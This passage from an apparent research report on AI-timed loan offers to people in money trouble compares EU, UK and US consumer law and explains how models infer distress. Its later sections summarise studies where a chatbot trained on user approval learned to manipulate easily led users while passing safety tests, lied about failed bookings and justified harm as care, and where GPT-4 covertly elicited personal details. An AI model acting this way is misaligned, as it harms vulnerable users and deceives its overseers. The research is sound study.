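The firm may also learn more over time, for example if an analyst reports that midnight offers sell best to people with empty accounts, or if borrowers in arrears complain. Managers then know what kind of circumstance the system exploits, even if they cannot name the people affected. The directive judges commercial practices by their effect on a typical person, so it would be strange if a firm could defend a practice aimed at thousands of people by arguing that Article 9(c) requires knowledge of a particular consumer's misfortune.

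A firm's lack of awareness would not end the case either. Article 9 lists factors to weigh, so a court can still consider the timing and persistence of the offers. But it would have to find undue influence without the factor that fits this case best, which requires awareness.

### Rules for lenders and advertisers

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) sets more specific duties for lenders. It replaces a 2008 directive that did not cover loans below €200, such as the app's €100 advances. Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, the new duties generally do not bind private lenders there, because a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on them.

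Under the new rules, advertising for credit must be fair, clear and not misleading, and must warn people that borrowing costs money. A lender must also tell consumers when it shows them a personalised offer based on automated processing of their personal data. The app could comply with a short notice that software had personalised the offer. It is unclear whether the app would also have to disclose that the software timed the offer for when the account ran out of money. It is also debatable whether a standard loan at a standard price becomes a "personalised offer" because of when it arrives.

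Before lending, the firm must check that the borrower is likely to repay. It must use relevant and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and it may not use data from social networks or sensitive categories of data such as health. These limits apply to the creditworthiness check and do not directly control which data the firm uses to decide when to advertise. The check also may not help the tenant much, since a firm whose app collects from incoming wages can expect repayment.

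The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online intermediaries, restricts advertising more directly by forbidding online platforms to target advertisements through profiling that uses sensitive data. The Act adopts the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which leaves out a person's finances. The ban therefore stops a social network from using inferred depression to target a loan advertisement, but not from using an inferred shortage of cash. It also applies only to online platforms, so it would not normally cover an app that sends loan offers to its own customers.

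### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is a proposal at the start of the legislative process and would not apply until 12 months after entering into force. It would carry over the 2005 directive's general clause and its rules on misleading and aggressive practices.

For people in money trouble, the main change is the wider rule on vulnerable consumers. The drafters took its wording about grave misfortunes and circumstances from Article 9(c). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age. A manager who has just lost a job would have a better claim under this text than under the present one, but a worker who runs short of money every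 month would still have to explain how that impairs their judgement.

The new rules on personalisation would do less for either of them. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, online platforms are already banned from using sensitive data in advertising, and Article 12 would extend that ban to all traders and also protect minors. It would not cover financial vulnerability. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred an option that included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. It left that ban out of Article 12, even though the proposal cites a political mandate to tackle online profiling, especially where traders exploit vulnerabilities for profit.

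Article 13's ban on harmful personalised prices might protect borrower B if the lender knew of B's situation with reasonable certainty. It would not apply to the app in the loan-offer example, because the app charges everyone €5.

The proposal's rules on design might cover some of the app's behaviour. Article 10 would forbid online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, its accompanying blacklist of ten deceptive designs includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An app that sends the tenant a new offer each time they dismiss one might fall under that item, but a single truthful offer at a bad moment would not.

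Domínguez de Olazábal supports the blacklist because existing law often prohibited such designs already, yet they spread while regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Authorities would face the same difficulty with offers that exploit money trouble through their timing, since they would still have to rely on the general rules. Traders would at least risk more, because the Commission itself could investigate widespread infringements and fine a trader up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

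### The UK's 2024 Act

The UK rewrote its version of the directive in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act's unfair-trading rules apply to practices from 6 April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces them. They keep most of the earlier law, including the average-consumer standard and the prohibitions on misleading, aggressive and careless practices.

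The UK Act treats vulnerability more broadly than the EU directive does. The CMA's guidance on the Act, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), lists age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in" as reasons why consumers may be vulnerable. The list is not exhaustive, and several reasons can combine. Examples of such circumstances include mourning, divorce and job loss. Unlike the proposed EU wording, the guidance does not require the circumstances to be grave enough to impair a person's judgement. People can also be vulnerable because of the product itself, if it appeals mainly to people in a weak position, as an emergency loan might.

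The UK rule also avoids much of the dispute over what a firm's model has inferred about its customers. A court or the CMA considers whether the trader could reasonably have foreseen that a group would be vulnerable to the practice, even if the trader did not actually foresee it. A company that sells advances until payday could reasonably foresee that some of its customers are short of money before payday and that a well-timed offer affects them more than others, even if nobody at the company knew about the tenant.

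The guidance also allows a more suitable benchmark when the trader targets a group. The CMA mentions credit advertisements aimed at "sub-prime" borrowers (people with poor credit records). It looks for signs of targeting in the advertisement's placement and language, the product and the context, so it does not need an explicit list of poor customers.

After identifying the right benchmark, the authority must still show that the practice was misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, and that it was likely to change the decision of the group's average member. It does not need evidence that the practice affected any actual consumer. Deciding whether to click through on a website counts as a decision, so the authority could start with the tenant's decision to open the midnight notification, before they had agreed to borrow anything.

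The CMA can now decide that a trader has broken these rules and fine it without going to court. For the Act's banned practices, the maximum fine is £300,000 or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA advises traders to check how their practices affect vulnerable groups and to keep evidence that they have done so. For a lender that uses a model to choose its audience, this would mean examining whom the model selects.

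### The tests side by side

The last column of the table shows how each test applies to one example. At midnight, an app that limits repeat borrowing sends a truthful offer of a €100 loan for a €5 fee to someone whose account is nearly empty.

| Law | Who is protected | Harm required | Intent or knowledge | Personalised practices | The midnight offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable through age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Intent unnecessary if the effect is shown | Covered if an AI system exploits the vulnerability | Probably lawful: too little harm |
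| 2005 directive, general clause | All consumers, judged by the average member of a targeted group | None, but a changed decision must be likely | No intent needed | No separate rule | Uncertain: the borrower is informed |
| 2005 directive, aggressive practices | As above | As above | Awareness needed for the misfortune factor | Timing and persistence count | Arguable if the misfortune is grave |
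| Consumer Credit Directive | People seeking or using consumer credit | None | No intent needed | Lender must disclose automated personalisation of an offer | Lawful if the lender meets its information and credit-check duties |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | All consumers, with wider protection for people in grave circumstances | Likely harm for the ban on personalised prices | Reasonable certainty of vulnerability for that ban | Bans some profiling for advertisements and prices | Outside the specific bans; general rules apply |
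| UK 2024 Act | All consumers, including people vulnerable through circumstances | None, but a changed decision must be likely | Reasonable foreseeability of vulnerability | Targeting affects the benchmark | Arguable, with a more favourable benchmark |

A warehouse worker with €14 left before payday would gain most from the UK wording. A British authority could fairly easily accept the worker's situation as a vulnerable circumstance. The dispute would then be about whether a lending app is aggressive or careless if it waits for that moment and then makes an honest offer.

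## US law on unfair and abusive practices

US federal authorities would judge the loan-offer example by two general tests, neither of which mentions AI or poverty. The first covers unfair practices in almost every kind of business and comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces against most companies other than banks. The second covers abusive practices in consumer finance and comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. That Act also bans unfair and deceptive practices in consumer finance (FDIC, 2024), so one lender can face both tests.

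If the firm behind the app started lending in the United States, charging $5 for a $100 advance, the FTC could act against it because it is not a bank. The CFPB probably could too, since its powers cover many financial products besides loans.

### The unfairness test

In the 1960s and 1970s the FTC judged unfairness by three factors: whether a practice injured consumers, whether it violated public policy, and whether it was unethical or unscrupulous. An official's 2003 speech, published by the FTC, criticises the agency for having used the public-policy factor in the 1970s to legislate. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC made injury its main concern and promised not to rely on unethical conduct alone. Congress wrote an injury test into the Act in 1994, as section 5(n). As Fair (2019) summarises the test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause an injury to consumers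 that meets three conditions:

1. The injury is substantial.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid it themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC can still use public policy as supporting evidence, but it could not win a case merely by showing that the app takes advantage of people in misfortune, which is roughly what Goodin means by exploitation.

Substantial injury usually means lost money. The FTC does not normally count emotional distress, and it disregards trivial or speculative harm, but it accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The capped app's small fees, collected from many people on benefits, might therefore qualify, although they would probably fall short of the AI Act's threshold. The FTC would first have to show that the fees are an injury. Getting the offer at midnight does not make a person lose money if they would have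 borrowed anyway. The injury is the fees on loans that people would not otherwise have taken, plus any overdraft charges they incur when the app collects.

How benefits weigh against harms depends on which practice the FTC challenges. Suppose 200 people borrow when a lending app sends its offers at noon, and 300 when it sends them at midnight. Some borrowers avoid a $35 overdraft charge and are each $30 better off after paying the app's $5 fee. The rest avoid no overdraft charge and each pay $20 in fees because they borrow four times in a row.

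| Borrowers | Gain $30 | Lose $20 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 who borrow at noon | 150 | 50 | +$3,500 |
| 100 more who borrow at midnight | 20 | 80 | −$1,000 |
| All 300 | 170 | 130 | +$2,500 |

The firm would defend its lending as a whole, which leaves customers $2,500 better off, so the FTC would do better to challenge only the midnight timing of the offers, which leaves customers $1,000 worse off. The FTC also has to count the costs of a remedy, but sending the offers at noon instead would cost little apart from the firm's lost sales.

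### Why "reasonably avoidable" is the weak point

The firm's best defence is that the tenant could have dismissed the notification. The FTC starts by assuming that consumers compare options and reject bad ones, and says it does not bring cases to second-guess their decisions. The tenant saw the fee and the repayment date, and could have turned off notifications weeks earlier.

The FTC could answer that the tenant does not know the app waits for nights like this one, and so has no reason to turn off its messages. But the test in section 5(n) is whether consumers can avoid the injury, which they may be able to do without knowing about the targeting. Someone who refuses the loan pays no fee, whether or not they know why the offer came. Secrecy helps the FTC only if the agency can show that the undisclosed timing made refusal unrealistic or hid a cost the borrower would otherwise have noticed.

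The case against the firm is stronger for new borrowers. Allcott and colleagues found that new borrowers tend to underestimate how likely they are to borrow again, so they may see the first $5 fee but not the series of fees after it. The firm could argue that experienced borrowers knew what they were choosing.

The 1980 letter describes the FTC's usual target as a seller who "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to consumers' free decisions. Under this wording, it might be enough that the firm took advantage of the tenant's rent deadline, even though it did not create the deadline. The letter also says that a way of avoiding injury must be practicable, since consumers could in theory hire experts to test every product. Its examples of unfair conduct include undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

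A footnote to that example limits its use. The case about patients mainly involved deception, and the FTC says it uses this power only against "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury". One truthful message about a $5 loan falls far short of that standard, though ten messages in one night to someone whose wages the app already collects would come closer.

### The abusiveness test

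The definition of an abusive practice is in the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024). A practice can be abusive because it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product. It can also be abusive because it takes unreasonable advantage of any one of three things:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
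- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests in selecting or using the product
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in their interests

Under the preceding paragraph of the statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The definition of abusiveness has none of these requirements. An authority can therefore bring an abusiveness case over a $5 fee without first proving that borrowers ended up worse off, the point that the mixed research on payday lending would make hardest to prove.

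The ban on interfering with understanding does not fit the app well, because the firm states the fee clearly and the hour of a notification is hardly a term of the loan. The three kinds of unreasonable advantage are more promising. The CFPB's 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* explained how the agency interpreted them.

The CFPB considered it irrelevant whether the firm had caused the consumer's lack of understanding or whether the consumer's mistake was reasonable. It was enough that some consumers misunderstood, even if most did not. People could also misunderstand a risk they had heard of, for example by not realising how likely it was. This would cover a new borrower who knows that some people borrow repeatedly but does not expect to be one of them.

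The second ground, inability to protect one's interests, comes closest to the tenant's problem. The CFPB read "inability" to include cases where protecting oneself is impractical because the necessary steps are very burdensome or the person does not know of them. It also included people who could protect themselves only by paying money they do not have. Serving such people was not abusive in itself, but taking unreasonable advantage of their lack of money might be. The secrecy of the targeting helps the authority more here than under the unfairness test, because a tenant who does not know how the app times its messages cannot take steps against it. The firm could still reply that dismissing a message is practical and that anyone with a phone knows how to do it.

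Reliance matters if the app presents itself as a helper. For example, it might promise to "watch your balance so you don't have to" and then use the balance to decide when the user is easiest to sell to. The CFPB thought it generally reasonable for people to rely on a firm that claims, in its advertising or elsewhere, to act in their best interest. It is harder to bring a case on this ground against a lender that makes no such claim.

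### When is an advantage unreasonable?

The word "unreasonable" must distinguish abuse from ordinary lending. The CFPB suggested asking whether the firm would have gained the same benefit if the consumer had not been in that predicament. Under this approach, the lender in the pricing example takes a windfall from borrower B, whose higher fee reflects only need, but not from borrower C, whose higher fee covers a risk of default.

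The CFPB also thought it was often unreasonable for a firm to benefit from, or be indifferent to, bad outcomes that result from one of the three circumstances. This view could help C, whose lender keeps renewing a loan that C cannot repay. It is also relevant to the app, because its model is optimised for profit per notification regardless of what happens to borrowers after they have paid.

Neither method gives a figure at which an advantage becomes unreasonable. The CFPB said that a qualitative judgment was enough and that even a relatively small advantage could be abusive. AFSA (2023), a trade association for consumer lenders, cited an industry letter's arguments that abusive conduct must be more egregious than unfair conduct and that the CFPB's policy statement did not properly separate reasonable from unreasonable advantage. Mogilnicki (2023), in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's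 Abusive Policy Statement*, also criticised the statement for unsupported conclusions.

The first objection has some force, because an authority that can call a practice abusive without proving injury has little reason to use the stricter unfairness test in consumer finance. But Congress required injury in the definition of unfair practices and left it out of the definition of abusive ones a few lines later, so lenders would need a court to add that requirement. The objection to "unreasonable" is stronger, because a firm designing a timing model in good faith could not tell from the statement how much extra profit from people short of money would be too much.

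### Does the 2023 statement still stand?

The CFPB withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It was one of 67 documents withdrawn together. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the agency as deciding that it should not enforce or rely on them during its review.

This was the second reversal in five years. Under a January 2020 policy, the CFPB intended to challenge conduct as abusive only when the harm to consumers outweighed the benefit. It rescinded that policy in March 2021, saying it was inconsistent with the standard Congress had set (regreport.info, *Bureau rescinds January 2020 statement limiting response to 'abusive' practices*, 2021).

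The withdrawal did not change the statute. A court can still find that a firm took unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect their interests, and the statute's text has never required proof of substantial injury for this. A lawyer for the tenant could still make the 2023 arguments, but could no longer present them as the federal regulator's view.

### Three enforcement cases

In 2014 the FTC sued the data broker LeapLab, which had acquired hundreds of thousands of payday-loan applications. According to the complaint, LeapLab sold about 5 per cent of them to lenders and the rest, for around 50 cents each, to non-lenders with no legitimate need for the data. One buyer used the bank details to take millions of dollars from applicants' accounts without their consent. The defendants who contested the case settled in 2016. The FTC's legal theory was unfairness. Loan applicants cannot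 avoid a theft that results from a sale they never hear about. In the loan-offer example, by contrast, the injury comes only after the tenant has accepted a visible offer.

The CFPB's 2014 action against the payday lender ACE Cash Express involved a business model closer to the app's. The CFPB found that collectors had used harassment and false threats to push borrowers who could not repay into taking out new loans. ACE's training manual contained a circular diagram in which a borrower's inability to pay led to another loan. The CFPB treated the practice as taking unreasonable advantage of consumers' inability to protect their interests, and ACE agreed to pay $5 million in refunds and a $5 million penalty. The same theory would fit an app that profits from repeat borrowing, but ACE's collectors put more pressure on borrowers than a polite notification does, and the diagram was unusually clear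 evidence of the business model.

The cash-advance app company FloatMe settled an FTC case in January 2024 for $3 million. The FTC alleged that FloatMe had deceptively promised quick, free money and had claimed without basis that an algorithm would raise users' borrowing limits. It also alleged that the company had illegally chosen to refuse advances to people whose income came from public assistance.

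The three cases show that authorities can punish firms for profiting from desperate people, but none required proof that a model had inferred a customer's distress. LeapLab's customers had shown their need by applying for a loan, ACE's had missed a payment, and FloatMe looked at the source of people's income.

### What the FTC learned about surveillance pricing

The FTC has studied surveillance pricing, its term for using personal data to set individual prices or decide which offers a person sees. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to hand over information, and in January 2025 its staff published initial findings based on documents from six of them.

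The staff found that the tools could use a person's location, demographics and browsing history, as well as small actions such as moving a mouse or leaving goods in an online shopping basket. The companies together had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing shops. To protect confidential information, the staff illustrated the findings with hypothetical cases. In one, a shop infers that a customer is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The parent is likely to pay more, even though each thermometer's price is the same for everyone.

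The findings describe what the tools can do, but not how often shops charged individual prices or whether people in financial distress paid more than others. They are therefore better evidence that firms can buy such tools than that firms use them to exploit poor customers. They do suggest where to look for exploitation, since a firm that records hesitation before a purchase has the sort of data that could be used to train a model to identify people who are short of money. Two commissioners objected to releasing the findings before the study was finished, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman a few days later.

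### The states

State attorneys general can also enforce the federal ban on abusive practices against many firms. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew an earlier interpretation of how far this power goes, but the power itself remains in the Dodd-Frank Act. States also have their own general consumer laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that attorneys general are using long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI products. State regulators have moved to fill the gap left by reduced federal oversight, according to a commentary from EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York.

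New York is the clearest example. Its main consumer law used to forbid only deceptive practices, so a firm that profited from desperation was unlikely to violate it if the firm told the truth. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, extended the ban to unfair and abusive practices from February 2026, with definitions close to the federal ones. A New York court could find the midnight offer abusive whatever the CFPB's current policy is. But only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive practices, so the tenant would have to persuade that office to take the case.

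In April 2025, New York's attorney general sued DailyPay and MoneyLion, alleging that their paycheck advances were illegal high-interest loans. In November 2026, the office announced an AI enforcement unit. The unit will deal with digital scams and privacy threats, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), and will lead enforcement of the state's safety law for the most advanced AI models, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026). The office would have to fit any investigation of a small lender's timing model around this other work.

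New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act is narrower. Since November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm to set a price from a customer's personal data must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Retailers challenged the requirement as compelled speech, and a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The Act exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial-privacy law, which probably include the app. Even without the exemption, the Act would not require the app to disclose anything, because everyone pays the same $5. Legislators in Colorado and California introduced bills in 2025 to prohibit surveillance pricing outright, but a ban limited to prices would not cover the app either, for the same reason.

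### Who pays for the recommendation?

A person who needs $100 tonight may soon ask an AI assistant where to get it. In late 2026 New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, requested information on AI agents that deal with consumers. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the questions cover use cases and risks, data and training, agents' actions and controls, and cybersecurity. The department has found that consumers are using agents to compare prices and manage their finances, and its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, wants the answers to inform future policy. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that New York regulators also want to know who pays when assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts.

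Payment for recommendations matters under the third type of abusiveness, which is taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. Suppose an assistant promises to find the cheapest way to cover the rent, but recommends a lender's app because the lender pays $8 for each new borrower, even though the user's own bank offers a free overdraft. An authority could argue that the operator took unreasonable advantage of the user's reliance on the assistant, without having to prove that the user was in distress or that the operator knew it. The CFPB issued a circular in 2024 on steering by digital intermediaries for financial products, but later withdrew it together with the policy statement on abusive practices.

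### A notice or a ban

If New York extended its disclosure law to the timing of offers, a tenant with rent due in the morning might be told, "We sent you this offer because our software predicts that you are short of money." The tenant would know why the offer came but would still have to pay the rent. These notices are most useful to people who have another choice, such as a well-paid customer who can wait a day or buy elsewhere. Journalists and officials could also collect the notices to find out which firms use these systems, and a firm might drop a practice that it would be embarrassed to describe.

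A notice could even weaken the tenant's legal position. Under the unfairness test, the firm could argue that a tenant who knew about the targeting could reasonably have avoided the injury. Under the abusiveness test, the notice would weaken the argument that the tenant did not know what to guard against, but not the argument based on the tenant's lack of money.

A rule against timing offers by signs of distress would leave the loan available. The tenant could still open the app and ask for $100, at any hour and at the same price. Supporters of disclosure can fairly object that a ban on personalisation would also stop discounts and useful reminders, and that some borrowers are glad of a midnight offer. But the rule on timing would mainly affect people who would not have borrowed without the prompt, and in the example of noon and midnight offers, 80 of those 100 people were worse off for borrowing.

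The FTC faced a similar choice in the case about cancer patients. It could have required the advertisers to disclose more, but it banned the advertisements entirely, partly because the patients were so susceptible. The choice was easier than it would be for an honest loan offer because the advertisements were deceptive.

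## How models learn who is in distress without being told

Firms do not always know when they are using signs of distress to time offers, which makes a rule against the practice harder to follow. The firm in the loan-offer example does not know because its model can come to favour distressed users through ordinary training.

### From late-night balance checks to a loan offer

Suppose the app has 10,000 users and 1,000 of them are in financial distress, but nobody has recorded which ones. Distress affects both how people use the app and how they respond to loan offers. Among distressed users, 60 per cent check their balance repeatedly after midnight, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Distressed users accept 16 per cent of offers and the others accept 2 per cent. Within each group, the acceptance rate is the same whether or not users check at night.

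The firm sends everyone one offer and records who accepts:

| Users | Number | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check repeatedly after midnight | 1,050 | 105 | 10% |
| Do not | 8,950 | 235 | 2.6% |

A simple model estimates the chance *p* that a user accepts as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *wx*)),

where *x* is 1 for users who check repeatedly after midnight and 0 for everyone else. Training adjusts the numbers *b* and *w*. If *w* starts at zero, the model predicts the same rate for both groups. After each recorded offer, the training procedure compares the prediction with the outcome *y* (1 for acceptance, 0 for refusal) and changes *w* by a small amount proportional to (*y* − *p*)*x*. The late-night group accepts more often than predicted, so these changes push *w* up until the predictions match the recorded rates, at about *b* = −3.61 and *w* = 1.42.

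The firm sends its next offer only to the 1,050 users with the highest scores. The offer reaches 600 of the 1,000 distressed users and 450 of the 9,000 others, so a distressed user is twelve times as likely to get it. The model's data has no column for distress. If the late-night group had accepted just as often for some other reason, *w* would have been the same.

A commercial model may have hundreds of columns, and the app's model is trained on profit rather than acceptance, but its numbers change for the same reason. The mechanism works only if distress changes how users respond to offers. If distressed users accepted no more often than anyone else, *w* would stay near zero, even though the late-night checks would still indicate who was probably in trouble. A model used to sell investment funds might steer offers away from the same people.

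### What the data contain

Information theory limits what a model can find out in this way. Write *D* for whether a user is in distress, *X* for the data about that user and *S* for the score that the model computes from *X*. The data processing inequality is

*I*(*D*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *X*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can only preserve or reduce the information that data contains about a person.

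When one user in ten is in distress, the uncertainty about any one user's state is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Knowing whether the user checks repeatedly after midnight reduces that uncertainty by 0.13 bits on average. A larger model or longer training cannot extract more information from this data column alone, but a second column, such as days until payday, might reduce the uncertainty further.

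What a model can learn about financial distress is limited by the information in its data, however the firm labels the columns. A shop that records only what it sold and when has little evidence of distress, while an app that reads bank transactions has nearly all it needs. Strümke and colleagues therefore first ask whether a suspect model's data contain enough information about a given vulnerability.

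The inequality also applies only to processing, so a firm can raise the limit by collecting more data. An app can gain new information about each user with every notification by sending offers at different hours and recording the responses, and a chatbot can ask users directly.

### Why deleting the income column changes little

A firm worried about targeting poor customers might delete the income column. Suppose five signs are each three times as common among distressed users as among others: a low income, late-night balance checks, very small transfers, bills paid on the last possible day and cash withdrawals on payday. Suppose also that the signs are unrelated to one another within each group.

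One user in ten is in distress, so the odds start at 1 to 9, and each sign multiplies them by three. A user with all five signs has odds of 243 to 9, or a 96 per cent chance of being in distress. If the firm deletes the income column, the four habits still give odds of 81 to 9, or 90 per cent. The firm would have to delete three of the five columns to lower the chance to 50 per cent.

Real signs of distress overlap, so five of them together are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. But overlap also makes deleting a data column less effective. If job title, employer and postcode already predict income closely, deleting the income column removes little information.

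Deleting a column helps when no other column holds the same information. An app that stopped reading account balances might lose track of who was about to run out of money, if nothing else in its data followed the balance. It would also lose the column it needed to check whether its offers were reaching those people.

### Signs of trouble in a furniture order

The best-known measurement of such traces comes from a German online furniture shop that delivers first and bills later. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed 270,399 purchases made there from October 2015 to December 2016. They counted a customer as defaulting if the shop passed the unpaid bill to a debt collector after three reminders. About 1 per cent of customers defaulted.

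The economists tried to predict default from ten facts that any website can collect, such as device type, email provider and time of order. They compared this "digital footprint" with a credit bureau score, which draws on a person's loans and past payments. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid, which is 50 per cent for guessing. The credit bureau score reached 68.3 per cent, the digital footprint 69.6 per cent and the two together 73.6 per cent.

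Some of the individual differences are large, as these default rates among customers with a credit score show:

| Trace | Default rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Order between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% | 0.89% between noon and 6 p.m. |
| Order from a mobile phone | 2.14% | 0.74% from a desktop computer |
| Name and address typed in lower case | 2.14% | 0.84% with capitals |
| Typing error in the email address | 5.09% | 0.88% without one |

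No single fact dominated the prediction, and almost all contributed to it. Apart from device and operating system, the facts were only loosely related to one another. This resembles the example of the five signs, where deleting one column has little effect.

These results concern default, which is a rough indicator of distress. The economists attributed 10 to 15 per cent of the defaults to fraud, and 98 per cent of the customers who ordered at night paid. A model with an AUC of 70 per cent is a weak guide to any one person, but a firm that sends thousands of offers does not need certainty about each recipient. The digital footprint also predicted later changes in customers' credit scores, which suggests that it reflects more than whether they would pay for one furniture order.

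The shop used the footprint to decide who could pay by invoice and charged everyone the same prices. Lenders elsewhere have since adopted similar methods. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes credit scoring based on unconventional data as widespread in Africa, where credit bureaus cover few people but mobile payments leave long records. It cites a 2020 study by Björkegren and Grissen in which phone call records predicted whether borrowers would repay very small loans.

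In Nairobi, default rates on digital loans have reached 40 per cent, according to *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), and lenders have responded by adding more data on consumer behaviour. With losses on that scale, a lender mainly needs to know whom to refuse. A lender with low losses could use the same ranking of customers to decide whom to approach, but none of these studies tested this.

### Income from ordinary conversation

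Language models can draw similar inferences from text that has nothing to do with money. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine models could infer eight personal traits, including age, location and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model was GPT-4, whose first guess was correct in 85.5 per cent of cases. In one example, it inferred that a commuter was in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a local traffic manoeuvre. That inference required knowing about Melbourne's traffic rules.

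Income was the hardest trait to infer, and GPT-4 was right in 62.5 per cent of only 40 cases. The researchers had labelled the profiles by reading them, so a "right" answer was one that matched the judgement of a careful human reader, who might have been wrong about the person's pay. The study is better evidence that models can match human guesses cheaply than that they can infer what people actually earn. The researchers estimated that using the model cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling.

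GPT-4 could still often infer personal traits from text after the obvious clues were removed, just as a model can infer income after the income column is deleted. When a commercial tool deleted places, dates, numbers and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent. The tool worked best on profiles that stated a trait openly. On the hardest profiles, where readers had to piece the answer together, accuracy across the tested traits fell only from 69 to 62 per cent.

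A chatbot can draw out personal details through conversation. In a simulation, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly trying to find out its partner's location, age and sex. Another copy played the partner and was told not to reveal them. The first copy guessed correctly 59 per cent of the time. No real people took part, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may do better.

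### Training that singled out one user in fifty

Berg et al. and Staab et al. set out to predict something about people, whereas the app's model finds distressed users only because they are profitable. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a language model can learn to single people out in this way.

The researchers started with a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users about their problems, and another language model supplied the users' approval or disapproval. The researchers trained the chatbot on the replies that received the most and least approval, then repeated the process. In one setting, the users described temptations such as drug use, violence or theft. Most approved of sensible advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged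 them to give in.

Even when that minority was only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still advising everyone else properly. It recognised them from background details in the conversation. In the main version, these details hinted that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report the same result without such hints. By the data processing inequality, the text must then still have contained some other difference between the two groups.

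A hypothetical example shows why training for user approval teaches a model to give harmful encouragement to easily led users and good advice to everyone else. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are easily led. Good advice wins approval from 4 of those 20 and 686 of the other 980. Harmful encouragement wins approval from 16 of the 20 and 98 of the 980.

| Policy | Approvals from the 20 | Approvals from the 980 | Total |
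|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 4 | 686 | 690 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Encouragement for the 20 only | 16 | 686 | 702 |

The selective policy gets the most approvals, but only 12 more than giving everyone good advice. A developer who watched only the total would see a slight improvement and no sign of the harm.

The researchers' standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed it too. When 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot scored no worse after training than before. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better. In a different setting, though, this filtering led a travel assistant to stop lying about failed bookings and learn to talk customers out of booking instead.

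When the researchers had a chatbot write down its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A firm that read such notes from a sales chatbot might find only concern for the customer.

The experiment is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to target vulnerable people without being asked to. However, it used small models from 2024 and involved no money or real users, and the researchers had written the easily led users into the simulation. The structure of the reward probably carries over to lending. The simulated users' approval did not distinguish good advice from bad, and a borrower's acceptance of an offer similarly does not show whether the loan is in their interests. Whether a lender's model would separate its customers as cleanly depends on how strongly distress shows in its data and how much extra profit distressed customers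 bring.

### Chatbots that carry advertising

Companies that run chatbots now have a commercial reason to detect which users are short of money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google put advertisements into its AI-written search summaries in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

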